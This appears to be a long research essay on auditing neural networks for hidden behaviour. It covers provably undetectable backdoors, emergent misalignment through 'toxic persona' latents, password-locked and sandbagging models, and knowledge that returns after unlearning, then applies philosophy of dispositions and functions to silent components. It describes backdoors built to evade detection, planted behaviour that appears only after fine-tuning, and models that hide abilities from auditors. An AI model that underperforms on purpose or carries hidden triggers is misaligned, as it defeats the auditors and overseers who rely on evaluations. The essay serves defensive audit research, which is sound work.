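In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first proofs that a hidden behaviour can be undetectable. One proof uses digital signatures, the cryptographic codes that prove who wrote a message, and applies to auditors who can only query the model. Another applies to auditors who can read every weight, but covers only networks with a single layer of random weights. Kalavasis and colleagues extended these results to arbitrary networks, including language models, using indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that is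 still impractical.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell a backdoored image classifier from a clean version of the same classifier with random noise added to its weights, even with access to all the weights. The proof assumes that a problem called Sparse PCA detection is hard. The result applies to pre-trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers.

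In that problem, a statistician receives samples of $d$ numbers each and has to decide which of two sources they came from:

$$y \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, I_d) \qquad \text{or} \qquad y \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, I_d + \theta\, v v^{\top})$$

The first source is pure noise. The second has slightly more variance along a hidden direction $v$, which involves only a few of the $d$ numbers. The assumption is that when the extra variance $\theta$ is small enough, no polynomial-time algorithm does noticeably better than guessing.

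Using the noisy classifier as the clean reference is open to question. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair test must not flag it because, under a mild condition, it gives the same answers as the original. But an auditor might reasonably flag it if the noise were recognisable, because honest developers seldom have a reason to add noise. An auditor who had the original weights could tell that someone had changed them. Subtracting them from the new weights would still leave the Sparse PCA problem, so the auditor would have no efficient way to tell whether the change was only noise.

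The theorem also describes what happens as layers get wider, so it doesn't establish how well a test could do on a layer of a given size, and its proof doesn't cover language models. In experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor who knew the original classifiers' accuracy might notice that the backdoored ones were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate.

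An older conjecture about planted cliques supports the Sparse PCA assumption. Suppose someone takes a random network of $n$ nodes and secretly connects $k$ of them all to each other. The conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm can detect this when $k$ is well below $\sqrt{n}$.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 does not disprove this conjecture, which rules out only polynomial-time algorithms for finding a planted clique. Researchers already knew a slower method that takes roughly $n^{\log n}$ steps, far fewer than the new 3-SAT algorithm needs on a problem of similar size. The conjecture remains unproved, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different.

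A backdoor that can't be detected may still be removable. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on neutralising backdoors without first detecting them. In their experiments, fine-tuning sometimes reduced the attack's success, but not reliably enough to serve as a defence by itself.

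## Can later training wake a silent component?

Later training can in principle make an unreachable component reachable, because it changes the weights. Experiments show that brief training can bring out behaviour a model doesn't normally display. But in the best-studied case, the components involved had already activated on rare occasions before that training.

### How a proof lapses

Take the earlier neuron with input weights of length 1 and a bias of −12, whose input never has a length above 10. That limit depends on the gains in the normalisation step before the neuron. If fine-tuning raises every gain by 25%, the limit rises to 12.5 and the neuron's largest possible pre-activation becomes positive:

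$$\text{before:}\quad 10 \times 1 - 12 = -2$$
$$\text{after:}\quad 12.5 \times 1 - 12 = +0.5$$

A ReLU neuron gets no gradient while it is silent, so its own weights and bias usually stay the same until changes in earlier layers cause some training input to activate it. After that, training updates them too. Dead latents can revive in much the same way while a dictionary trains. In a model with SiLU gates, the gradient is almost never exactly zero, so training can change the neuron's own weights from the start.

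The larger a proof's margin, the more the weights can change before it stops holding. This neuron stays unreachable until the gains have risen by 20%, but with a bias of −10.1, a rise of just over 1% would make it reachable. Recomputing the bound takes very little time, so an auditor has no reason to rely on the old one after the weights change.

Someone can prepare a model so that a planted behaviour appears only after fine-tuning or quantisation (rounding the weights to fewer bits).

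Nobody seems to have tracked how many silent neurons in a large language model become active after fine-tuning. Researchers have mostly studied behaviours and directions instead.

### The persona latents in GPT-4o

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause inside the model. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of either insecure code or wrong advice in one of eight fields, such as health or car maintenance. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, and it first suggests robbing a bank.

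Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on 136 billion tokens at the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, then searched it in three steps.

1. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.
2. They added the direction of each of the top 1,000 latents to the original model. They kept the ten that caused the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
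3. They subtracted the same directions from the misaligned models to see whether the behaviour went away.

The strongest of the ten was a latent named "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original model answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment, almost completely in those trained on insecure code but less in those trained on bad legal advice. The latent became more active when only 5% of the training examples were wrong, even though the models still gave no misaligned answers on the test. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

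This latent was already active before the fine-tuning. On web text, it activated most strongly on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activated on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) that ask the model to play a character without restraints. Wang and colleagues also found text that activated each of the other nine latents. The study therefore shows that fine-tuning can strengthen directions the model already uses, which is a weaker claim than saying it can wake a component that nothing had activated.

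However, the toxic persona latent activated very little on ordinary instructions. An auditor who sampled only those could have dismissed it as practically unused.

Fine-tuning also weakened some latents. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, describes one such latent that normally activates most strongly at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Adding its direction back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. A behaviour can therefore emerge partly because training weakens something that normally prevents it. An auditor who checked only for newly active components would miss this weakening.

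### Replications in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice made 17–35% of answers misaligned. Adding the direction of a single latent to Gemma 3 27B raised the rate to 62%, and steering lowered it to about 1% in some misaligned models.

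Of the 126 latents selected because their descriptions sounded relevant, 25 caused misalignment. As a control, three of the models were steered with random latents from the 200 whose activation had risen most. These caused an average of at most 0.2% misaligned answers, compared with 2–5% for the selected latents, so not just any strengthened direction would have done the same.

But subtracting the latents that caused the most misalignment did not always remove it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the strongest one failed to realign the models across all three kinds of advice. As with the German backdoor in Gaperon, forcing a component on and removing it can lead to different conclusions about its role.

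Vetter and colleagues note that their method, which relies on these dictionaries, can only show which existing latents became stronger or weaker, so it would miss a direction that fine-tuning had created. A crosscoder trained on both versions of the model could find one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that the main misalignment latent in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.171 to a known toxic persona direction. That is about ten times what a random direction would typically give in a space of this size, but far from a match. The latent was about as similar to a refusal direction (0.175). It may combine several older directions, or part of it may be new.

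### Password-locked models

A hidden ability is easier to study if the researchers put it there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a much weaker one when it doesn't. They then fine-tuned these models without the password and measured how much of the ability came back.

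For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the locked ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others, even when each area had its own password.

Recovery was less successful in several cases:

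- With demonstrations from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the hidden level, however many there were.
- Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers, worked poorly when the locked model almost never answered correctly. It failed entirely on a model locked into producing random tokens.
- Training on subjects that the lock had not covered did little to unlock the rest.
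- In a small test model, researchers needed two to four times as much data if the lock had been part of training from the start.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this on larger models. One team hid abilities in some of the models, and another tried to identify which ones were sandbagging (performing below their real ability). Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Training on demonstrations of tasks where the models weren't sandbagging did not, which agrees with the third case above. But the same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a quick improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding something. Even with this training, the auditors classified only two of five models correctly.

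A failure to improve also does not prove that an ability is absent. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) gives results for two password-locked Mistral models. The fine-tuning figures are averages of five runs, given with their spread.

| Method | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
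| Low-rank fine-tuning | 39.2% ± 11.9 | 21.5% ± 11.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2% ± 17.1 | 17.8% ± 4.2 |

Examples in the prompt recovered far more than fine-tuning did, and the fine-tuning runs varied so much that an auditor who tried only one could easily have underestimated the model.

The clearest evidence that the ability was there all along comes from restoring it without changing any weights. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, found the direction $v$ that separates a model's activations with and without the password. They then replaced each activation vector's component along $v$ with the value $t^\star$ that it has when the password is present:

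$$h \;\mapsto\; h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^\star v$$

Making this edit at a few layers recovered 94–101% of the lost accuracy in eleven locked models, while editing along a random direction recovered none. The edit is the same for every question, so it can't supply the answers.

In one small model, the component was −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. Accuracy stayed low until the component had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then rose sharply. Setting it to zero moved it only 29% of the way and recovered 26% of the lost accuracy. An auditor who tried only that would have concluded that the direction hardly mattered.

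The method needs examples of the model performing honestly, which an auditor may not have. It also failed on circuit-broken models, which developers have trained to redirect their activations on chosen material. Le and colleagues suggest that later layers undo the edit.

### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget dangerous material, which is called unlearning, but the knowledge often comes back. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a small number of samples of the forgotten material or related text fully restored it. Training on hazardous biology also restored knowledge of cyberattacks, and vice versa, but unrelated samples restored nothing.

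*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that forgotten facts returned after retraining on sentences of the same form about different entities, but not after retraining on text about the same entities in another format. The sentences about different entities could not have taught the model those facts, so some trace of the facts must have survived in the weights.

Other results are harder to interpret because the retraining data contains the forgotten facts. In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), ten passes over such data raised a recovery score to 0.999 for one unlearning method, 0.820 for another and 0.752 for a third. A model that had never known the facts could also learn a good deal from ten passes, so the fair control is to give such a model the same retraining and compare the gains. Another solution is to retrain on some of the forgotten facts and test on the rest, as *Robust LLM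 Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) does.

A low recovery rate can be just as misleading. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two that still worked well regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Some others regained little only because unlearning had ruined their general behaviour.

### Waking a capacity or building one

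If a behaviour appears after fine-tuning, the training may have activated a capacity already in the weights or built a new one, perhaps in units that had been inactive. Three kinds of evidence help distinguish these possibilities.

If a model improves greatly after very little training, that is evidence it already had the ability. A single solution to a programming problem can't teach a model to program, so a model that solves hundreds of new problems after training on one must already have had most of the ability. But a model without hidden abilities can also improve from one example, perhaps because it learns what format the test expects. The auditor should train a comparable model known to be honest on the same example and compare how much each improves.

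Transfer is another sign that training woke an existing skill rather than building a new one. Training that builds a skill should mainly help with what the data covers, but the locked models also recovered abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. Transfer is weaker evidence when the trained task and the recovered one share a skill that the model could have learned from either.

The third is whether the behaviour uses the same directions before and after. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared low-rank and full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code. Low-rank fine-tuning restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions, while full fine-tuning can change every weight freely. They measured how far each method moved the model's activations along a misaligned persona direction they had calculated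 from misaligned and aligned answers.

| | Low-rank fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Cosine between the change in activations and the persona direction | +0.11 | −0.10 |

The persona direction already distinguished misaligned from aligned answers in the base model's activations, with an AUROC of about 0.89. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that low-rank training was too constrained to build a dedicated circuit for insecure code, so it used the existing persona instead, while full fine-tuning had enough freedom to build the circuit. Consistent with this, the share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% to 1.3% as they raised the rank from 1 to 64.

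The evidence for recruitment is fairly strong, but the dedicated circuit is mostly inferred from the persona's absence. The contrast also depends on the data and the model. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned. Low-rank training on insecure code produced few misaligned answers at any rank in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

The same question applies to a single neuron that was silent before fine-tuning and active afterwards. An auditor with both sets of weights could put the neuron's old input and output weights back into the new model. If the neuron still activates on the same text and has the same effect on the answer, its role was already in its weights and only the activity upstream changed. If the effect disappears, fine-tuning created at least part of that role. The auditor would need to check the effect as well as the activation,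 because a large enough shift upstream could also activate a neuron that had learned nothing.

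## What do debates over unobserved entities and unused powers imply?

Philosophers have long argued over whether to believe in things that nobody has observed, such as electrons, and whether an object can have a power it never uses. Both debates bear on silent components, but the first doesn't apply directly. Physicists infer that electrons exist from their effects because nobody can see them, whereas an auditor with the model file can read a silent neuron's weights exactly. But nobody has observed the neuron's activity, which makes it hard to tell what the neuron can do or what it is for.

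A silent latent is more like the electron. Its directions are also numbers in a file, but we can't tell from the file whether the model itself uses them. Researchers at Anthropic had this problem even with latents that activate. In small networks that classify handwritten digits, the latents matched individual digits well, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these latents were "true features" or only clusters of similar images. They had hoped to find a number of latents beyond which reconstruction stopped improving much, which would have suggested how many features there were, but they found no such number.

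### Success and idle parts

Scientific realists believe that our best theories are at least roughly true, including their claims about unobservable things. Their best-known argument is Hilary Putnam's, that if there were no electrons, it would be a miracle that theories about electrons predict so much so accurately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes the objection that this argument ignores base rates. How strongly a theory's success suggests that it is true depends on how common true theories are, which nobody knows. Similarly, how much it means when a detector flags a checkpoint depends on how common the thing it detects is among checkpoints.

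Good reconstruction is also weak evidence that a dictionary's latents, even the active ones, correspond to real features. The dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data reconstructed it fairly well but missed most of its features.

A model's success is no evidence for claims about components that have never been observed to activate. Many successful scientific theories turned out to be partly wrong, so realists have become selective about which parts to believe. Philip Kitcher distinguishes a theory's working posits, which its successes depend on, from its idle parts, and recommends believing only in the working posits. A standard example of an idle part is the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Later physicists kept their equations for reflection and refraction, which worked, but abandoned the ether. Stathis Psillos defends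 realism on similar grounds, arguing that the false parts of past theories did not produce their successes.

Latent $i$ contributes $f_i(x)\,W_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$ to the reconstruction, so if $f_i(x) = 0$ on every token in a sample, deleting the latent changes none of the sample's reconstructions. The latent is idle in this strict sense, and the dictionary's accuracy gives no reason to think that the model uses the latent's direction. Nor is this a reason to deny that the model uses it, because an idle posit can still be true.

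The same reasoning applies to claims about a silent neuron's role. The neuron exists, but a claim such as "it detects forged invoices" can't help explain how the model performed on a sample where the neuron stayed at zero.

Chris Olah's comparison of rare features to dark matter doesn't strengthen the case for silent latents, because a latent that has never activated doesn't account for anything anyone has observed. Anthropic's July 2024 update explains that "dark matter" originally meant matter that astronomers couldn't observe directly but whose influence they could. Claude's answers about small coffee shops are an influence of this kind, and something in the model has to account for them.

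The philosopher Kyle Stanford and others have discussed the objection to selective realism that people often judge idleness in hindsight. They look at which parts of an old theory survived and then credit its successes to those parts. An auditor working with a dictionary can avoid this by deleting latents and measuring the error, without knowing which latents later research will support. But a part is idle only relative to some success, and hindsight can still affect which success the auditor chooses to explain. In the Fine-Pruning experiments, the trigger detectors were idle relative to accuracy on clean inputs but active in the backdoor, which the researchers could see only because they had the trigger.

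Stanford also argues that scientists often fail to think of the theory that will eventually replace theirs. Something like this happened with the ultralow-density cluster. When Nanda found that dictionaries from two seeds agreed on a direction, it was reasonable to think the direction reflected something the model represented, because nobody had yet explained how the training recipe could produce the agreement. The four hypotheses about silent components may also omit an explanation that nobody has thought of yet.

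Realists are more confident that an entity exists when scientists can detect it by physically unrelated means. Ian Hacking's example is the dense bodies in blood platelets, which show up under both light and electron microscopes. Two dictionaries that differ only in their random seed are more like two photographs from the same microscope. If a latent has never activated, even a more independent method could corroborate little beyond its direction.

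### Observable and observed

Bas van Fraassen rejects realism in favor of what he calls constructive empiricism. On this view, science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that what they imply about observable things is true. Scientists can accept and work with such a theory while remaining agnostic about its unobservable parts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, "observable" here means observable without instruments. The moons of Jupiter qualify because we would see them if we were near enough, but a cell under a microscope does not.

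Taken strictly, this distinction makes every activation unobservable, because nobody can see the charges in a chip's memory. It is more useful to an auditor if we count recordings as observations. A silent neuron's activation is then *observable* if the model would produce it on some permitted input, and *observed* only if an auditor has run such an input. An unreachable neuron's activation is not observable.

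Empirical adequacy covers everything observable that actually happens, including in the future. Gideon Rosen points out that our evidence fits equally well whether a theory is adequate to all observable phenomena or only to those observed so far. Similarly, if an auditor sees a neuron stay silent on ten million tokens, that evidence fits both the claim that it will stay silent throughout the model's use and the claim that it was merely silent on those tokens.

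Bradley Monton and van Fraassen argue against limiting science to the second, safer kind of claim. Scientists would then, they say, have no scientific reason to create phenomena nobody has seen before, which good scientists do all the time. Likewise, an auditor who wanted only a correct record of past activations would have no reason to run another prompt.

Dellsén (2024), in *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, makes a similar argument against van Fraassen. If science aims only at empirical adequacy, extending what we can observe seems pointless, because it can only turn an adequate theory into an inadequate one. An auditor who lists the components they have not seen activate has a comparable incentive not to look further, because running the model on more text can only remove components from the list.

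A bigger problem for audits is that empirical adequacy concerns only what actually happens. If nobody ever types a backdoor's trigger, a description of the model that omits the backdoor can be empirically adequate. But an attacker could type the trigger, so a security claim has to cover inputs that may never occur.

James Ladyman argues that van Fraassen can't avoid claims of this kind either, because calling something observable when nobody ever observes it means claiming that someone would observe it under other conditions. Monton and van Fraassen reply that such claims follow from facts about how the object and the observer are made. Ladyman answers that they follow only if science has found real laws and not just convenient regularities, which is more than an empiricist wants to assume.

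This dispute matters less for a network. Its weights and arithmetic determine every activation for every input, including inputs nobody will ever type. We only have to assume the computer would do the arithmetic correctly. The difficulty is practical, because there are far too many inputs to check.

### Manipulating a component, or making one

Hacking believes in electrons because physicists use them as tools. *Experimentation and scientific realism* (1983) describes how J. J. Thomson and Robert Millikan measured the electron's mass and charge, and how later physicists used what they knew about electrons to investigate other things. One device fires polarised electrons to study the weak nuclear force. Hacking argues that once experimenters can reliably use electrons this way, the electron "has ceased to be something hypothetical".

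Some active latents do well on this criterion. Researchers added the toxic persona direction to GPT-4o to make it misbehave and subtracted it from misaligned models to make them behave better. They used the direction as a tool to investigate something else, namely why fine-tuning on insecure code had such broad effects.

Hacking's criterion is easier to misapply to a silent latent, because almost any large addition to the residual stream changes the output. The criterion requires experimenters to understand the entity's causal powers well enough to produce predictable results with it, so an effect on the output is not enough.

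Even if a silent latent's direction passes an intervention test, we learn only that later layers respond to it predictably. Electrons from a laboratory device are the same as those in a rock, but an activation that an auditor forces on a model may be one the model never produces by itself. The same is true of a silent neuron, even though its existence was never in doubt.

Another of Hacking's arguments applies to planted behaviours. A machine can draw a grid, shrink it until nobody can see it, and manufacture it at that size. Under a microscope, the tiny grid has the same shape as the large one. Hacking says we know the image is accurate because "we made the grid to be just that way", and because microscopes that work on unrelated physical principles show the same shape. Van Fraassen replies that this assumes the machine succeeded in making the invisible grid, which is the point in dispute.

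Researchers who plant a backdoor are in a similar position. They know the model has one because they trained it in, and they can confirm this by entering the trigger. But they made only the training data and the behaviour. They didn't choose which neurons would detect the trigger, so "we made it" doesn't support a claim about any particular neuron. The argument works better for the models of Zeng and colleagues, who edited chosen neurons directly. Van Fraassen's reply is also weaker for these models, because anyone can open the file and check that the edit succeeded.

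### Powers that nobody has exercised

The oldest relevant argument is about whether unused powers exist at all. The Megarians, a Greek school of philosophy, held that a thing can act only while it is acting. Aristotle argues in *Metaphysics* that this view has absurd consequences. A builder who stopped work would lose the skill of building and somehow have to regain it to start again. People would go blind many times a day, and anyone sitting down would be unable to stand up.

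An auditor who infers that a component can't activate because it hasn't is making the Megarian mistake of assuming that a thing has a power only while exercising it. On that view, every neuron at zero on one token would lose the power to activate, and some would regain it on the next token, even though no weights had changed.

However, Aristotle's builder has built before, whereas a silent component has never been observed to activate. We can instead use Aristotle's positive test, under which a thing is capable of something if nothing impossible would follow from its doing it. A neuron passes if some permitted input would activate it, which is what "reachable" means. But the test is easy to pass, since the neuron that activates on one random vector in 32,000 would probably pass it too, whether or not it has learned anything.

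In the twentieth century, philosophers tried to define such powers, which they call dispositions, in terms of observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes one proposal by Rudolf Carnap, that if an object is put into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This works for sugar in tea but leaves open whether a dry sugar cube is soluble. An activation count has the same gap because it classifies a component only on the inputs that the auditor ran.

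The natural next step was to ask what would happen. On the simple conditional analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. For a component $c$ in a network with weights $\theta$, the corresponding definition is

$$c \text{ is disposed to activate on input } s \iff a_c(s;\,\theta) > 0$$

where $a_c$ is the activation that $c$ would have if the network processed $s$. With the weights fixed, this looks like a complete answer. C. B. Martin showed that the simple analysis fails for objects in general, and Martin's examples have counterparts in how people test and use networks.

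### When the test changes the thing

Martin imagines an electro-fink, a device attached to a dead wire that instantly makes the wire live if a conductor touches it. The conditional "if touched, it would conduct" is therefore true of the wire even while it is dead. Run in reverse, the device makes a live wire go dead whenever a conductor touches it, so the conditional is false of a wire that is live. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if the test for it would remove it.

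In other counterexamples, the disposition doesn't change. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material wouldn't break if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say the packing *masks* its fragility. *Teleological Dispositions* gives the example of a poison, which is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it even though a person who also takes the antidote would survive. Fragility can also be *mimicked*. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive sound when struck, and someone who hates that sound might come and tear it apart.

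| Example | What happens to the disposition | Counterpart in a network |
|---|---|---|
| Dead wire that goes live when touched | The test creates it | Fine-tuning teaches a skill that the model lacked |
| Live wire that goes dead when touched | The test removes it | A service loads safer weights when it recognises a trigger |
| Glass in packing material | It stays, but something blocks the effect | A filter deletes the harmful reply |
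| Styrofoam dish that someone tears apart | It was never there, but the effect appears | An auditor adds a large vector, which itself causes the strange output |

David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) repairs the analysis by adding a condition on the object's prior state. An object is disposed to give a response if it already has an intrinsic property $B$ that, if retained long enough, would combine with the stimulus to cause the response. In a network, $B$ is the weights, or the part of them that produces the behaviour. To apply Lewis's test, an auditor has to freeze the weights and then run the input. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so an auditor who uses it needs separate evidence that the ability was already in the old ones.

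Lewis rejects a simpler repair that would hold *all* the object's intrinsic properties fixed. A glass that kept all of them when struck wouldn't bend or vibrate, so it wouldn't break. In a network, changes in the activations are like the bending and vibrating, so the test has to hold the weights fixed but let the activations change.

Lewis also requires $B$ to be the complete cause, as far as the object's own properties go. Suppose a model contains a neuron that detects a trigger but has no effect on later layers. Fine-tuning on triggered text might connect the neuron to those layers, and it would then help cause the bad behaviour. But the model was not disposed to the behaviour before the fine-tuning, because it had only part of the required cause.

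### Which thing has the disposition?

Lewis assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. To defend this, he imagines a sorcerer ready to cast a protective spell on one fragile glass the moment anything strikes it. The glass wouldn't break if struck. But it is identical to the other fragile glasses from the same production line, so Lewis concludes that it is just as fragile as they are and that the protection comes from the sorcerer.

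Two copies of the same model file are duplicates in this sense. If a company runs one copy behind a system that switches to safer weights when it recognises a trigger, and somebody else downloads the other copy, both copies have the same disposition to misbehave. As with the glass and the sorcerer, an auditor who tested only the company's service would be testing the model and the switching system together.

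By the same reasoning, a model can contribute to damage without itself having a dangerous disposition. Lewis describes Willie, a weak pacifist with a very big brother who is neither weak nor a pacifist. Messing with Willie is dangerous, but Lewis thinks the relevant disposition belongs to the brother. Likewise, if a model's harmless output causes damage only because a badly written program acts on it, the dangerous disposition belongs to the program or to the two together.

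The claim that a neuron can activate is also ambiguous unless it specifies whether the stimulus is a text or an internal vector. The earlier neuron with a bias of −12 would activate if given a vector of length 13 along its weights, but no text can produce one that long. The neuron is therefore disposed to respond to some vectors, but the network is not disposed to activate it in response to any text. Lewis makes a related point about pairs of objects, arguing that a disc can keep its power to look yellow to someone even if that power is never exercised because the observer would change as soon as the two met.

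Masks are harder for Lewis's analysis than finks. A wrapped glass keeps its molecular structure when struck and still doesn't break, so by Lewis's definition it doesn't seem to be fragile. Schlosser, in *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees that the original analysis fails here and proposes a reformulation. Lewis himself responds by specifying the stimulus more fully, so that a poison is something disposed to kill if swallowed *without its antidote*. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen extend this approach to finks, which lets them keep the simple analysis. On their view, the wrapped glass is disposed to break when struck without its wrapping, but not disposed to break when struck.

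The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a tension in Lewis's position. If duplicates must have the same dispositions, the wrapped glass should be as fragile as an unwrapped one, however we define the stimulus. Auditors don't need to resolve this. They can truthfully report both that a model gives harmful answers without the filter and that it does not give them with it.

A mask can also be part of the model. In OpenAI's follow-up on emergent misalignment, researchers found a latent whose direction suppressed misaligned answers when they added it back. Suppose one part of a network would push towards a harmful answer and another part would reliably cancel that push. The first part then has a disposition that the whole network lacks until fine-tuning weakens the second part.

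A claim about what a network would do if triggered is therefore definite only when the speaker specifies details including the weights and their numerical precision, the exact trigger and the rest of the prompt, any software that changes the input or output, and whether the response is a neuron's activation or the model's reply. If the model's output is partly random, the claim also needs a probability. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman object to the usual conditional analyses because dispositions come in degrees, as when one glass is more fragile than another. Gaperon's French trigger is an example, since it works less reliably with its words in one order than in the others.

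Some dispositions also require the response to come about in a particular way. Lewis doubts that styrofoam counts as fragile just because someone would tear it up. But HIV counts as a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by disabling the body's defences against other infections. "Dangerous" seems to work like "lethal", so a component that only switches off refusals is dangerous even if other parts of the model write the harmful answer. "Detector" is more like "fragile", so a neuron that a gibberish string happens to activate isn't a detector of that string in any useful sense.

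### What a silent component is for

Calling a neuron a detector attributes a function to it, and philosophers disagree about what functions are. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. On the selected-effects view, which Neander (1991) defends in *Functions as Selected Effects*, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. In Garson's example, if stripes deter biting flies, and zebras have stripes today because stripes deterred flies in the past, then deterring flies is their function. García-Valdecasas and Deacon, in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, call this the most widely accepted historical account of function, though they reject it.

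Cummins (1975), in *Functional analysis*, questions the assumption that a part's function has to explain why the part is there. On Cummins's alternative, the causal-role view, a part's function is its contribution to something the system can do, whatever the part's history.

The selected-effects view applies to networks only if training is a kind of selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats it as artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the training loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, for whom an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped create or reinforce the behaviour in the past. The paper looks for this history in a language model's pretraining and fine-tuning. *The Vector Grounding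 Problem* (2023) more cautiously says that models clearly undergo something like learning, but that it is less clear whether they undergo the right kind of selection.

Whether the theory applies to trained networks depends on how strictly we read it. Buller quotes a definition from Ruth Millikan on which items have functions only if they exist through "reproduction from ancestors having similar traits". Gradient descent adjusts one network in place rather than breeding a population of networks and keeping the best. But according to Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Justin Garson and David Papineau extend the theory to selection without reproduction. Training fits this broader version much better, because it strengthens some responses and weakens others according to their effects.

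We can make the idea roughly precise. At training step $t$, let $\Delta w_t$ be the change in a component's weights and $L$ the loss on held-out examples. To a first approximation, the total amount by which these changes lowered the loss is

$$S = -\sum_t \nabla_w L_t \cdot \Delta w_t$$

Held-out examples are necessary because a small gradient step nearly always lowers the loss on its own batch, even when it only fits noise. Computing $S$ separately for different kinds of example would help show what the changes were for. If someone trains a backdoor into a model and a neuron comes to detect the trigger, the neuron's $S$ should be large for examples with the trigger and close to zero for the rest. The neuron has the function of detecting the trigger, even if it never activates during an audit.

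A latent that has been silent since initialisation, and that nobody tried to revive, is the opposite case. Its gradient was zero at every step, so $S$ is zero for every kind of example. If training also shrinks all weights slightly at each step, the latent's weights will change, but $S$ stays at zero because the change did not affect the loss. On the selected-effects view, this latent has no function. On the causal-role view, it also has no function in the model, because the model runs identically without the dictionary.

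A neuron that was active early in training and then died is an intermediate case. It has a history of selection, but it may have lost its role long before training finished. Biologists would call such a trait vestigial. An auditor could detect this by plotting the sum from the loss calculation over time.

Outside auditors rarely have a record of training, and they can't recover it from behaviour alone. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes 20 experiments in which pairs of networks with different training histories trained on the same final data. Most pairs came to behave alike, but their internal representations still differed in ways that reflected their histories. In a longer test, the difference persisted through 50,000 further updates. History can therefore leave traces inside a network, but auditors can't infer the history of a single silent neuron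 from a measure of whole representations.

### Weights with no history

Directly edited weights are a hard case for the selected-effects view. Zeng and colleagues made unused neurons respond to a trigger by changing the model file, so no training step strengthened those responses. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses the general problem that, on this theory, a creature with no evolutionary history would have no biological functions, even if it were just like one that had evolved. By the same reasoning, if two networks had identical weights, only the one that acquired its backdoor through training would contain a trigger detector.

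Defenders of the theory can reply that Millikan also recognises *derived* functions, which something new can inherit from whatever produced it. An edited neuron could then get its function from the purpose of the person who edited it, as a new tool does from its maker. A copied checkpoint is even easier for the theory to explain, because it descends from an ancestor with the same traits.

The causal-role view needs no such additions. On this view, the edited neuron's function is to contribute to the model's capacity to give the planted answer. This notion is more useful to an auditor who wants to know what a model might do, because the harm doesn't depend on how the weights got their values. History still matters for estimating how likely a silent neuron is to be a detector, since few neurons without a history of training or editing would detect anything specific.

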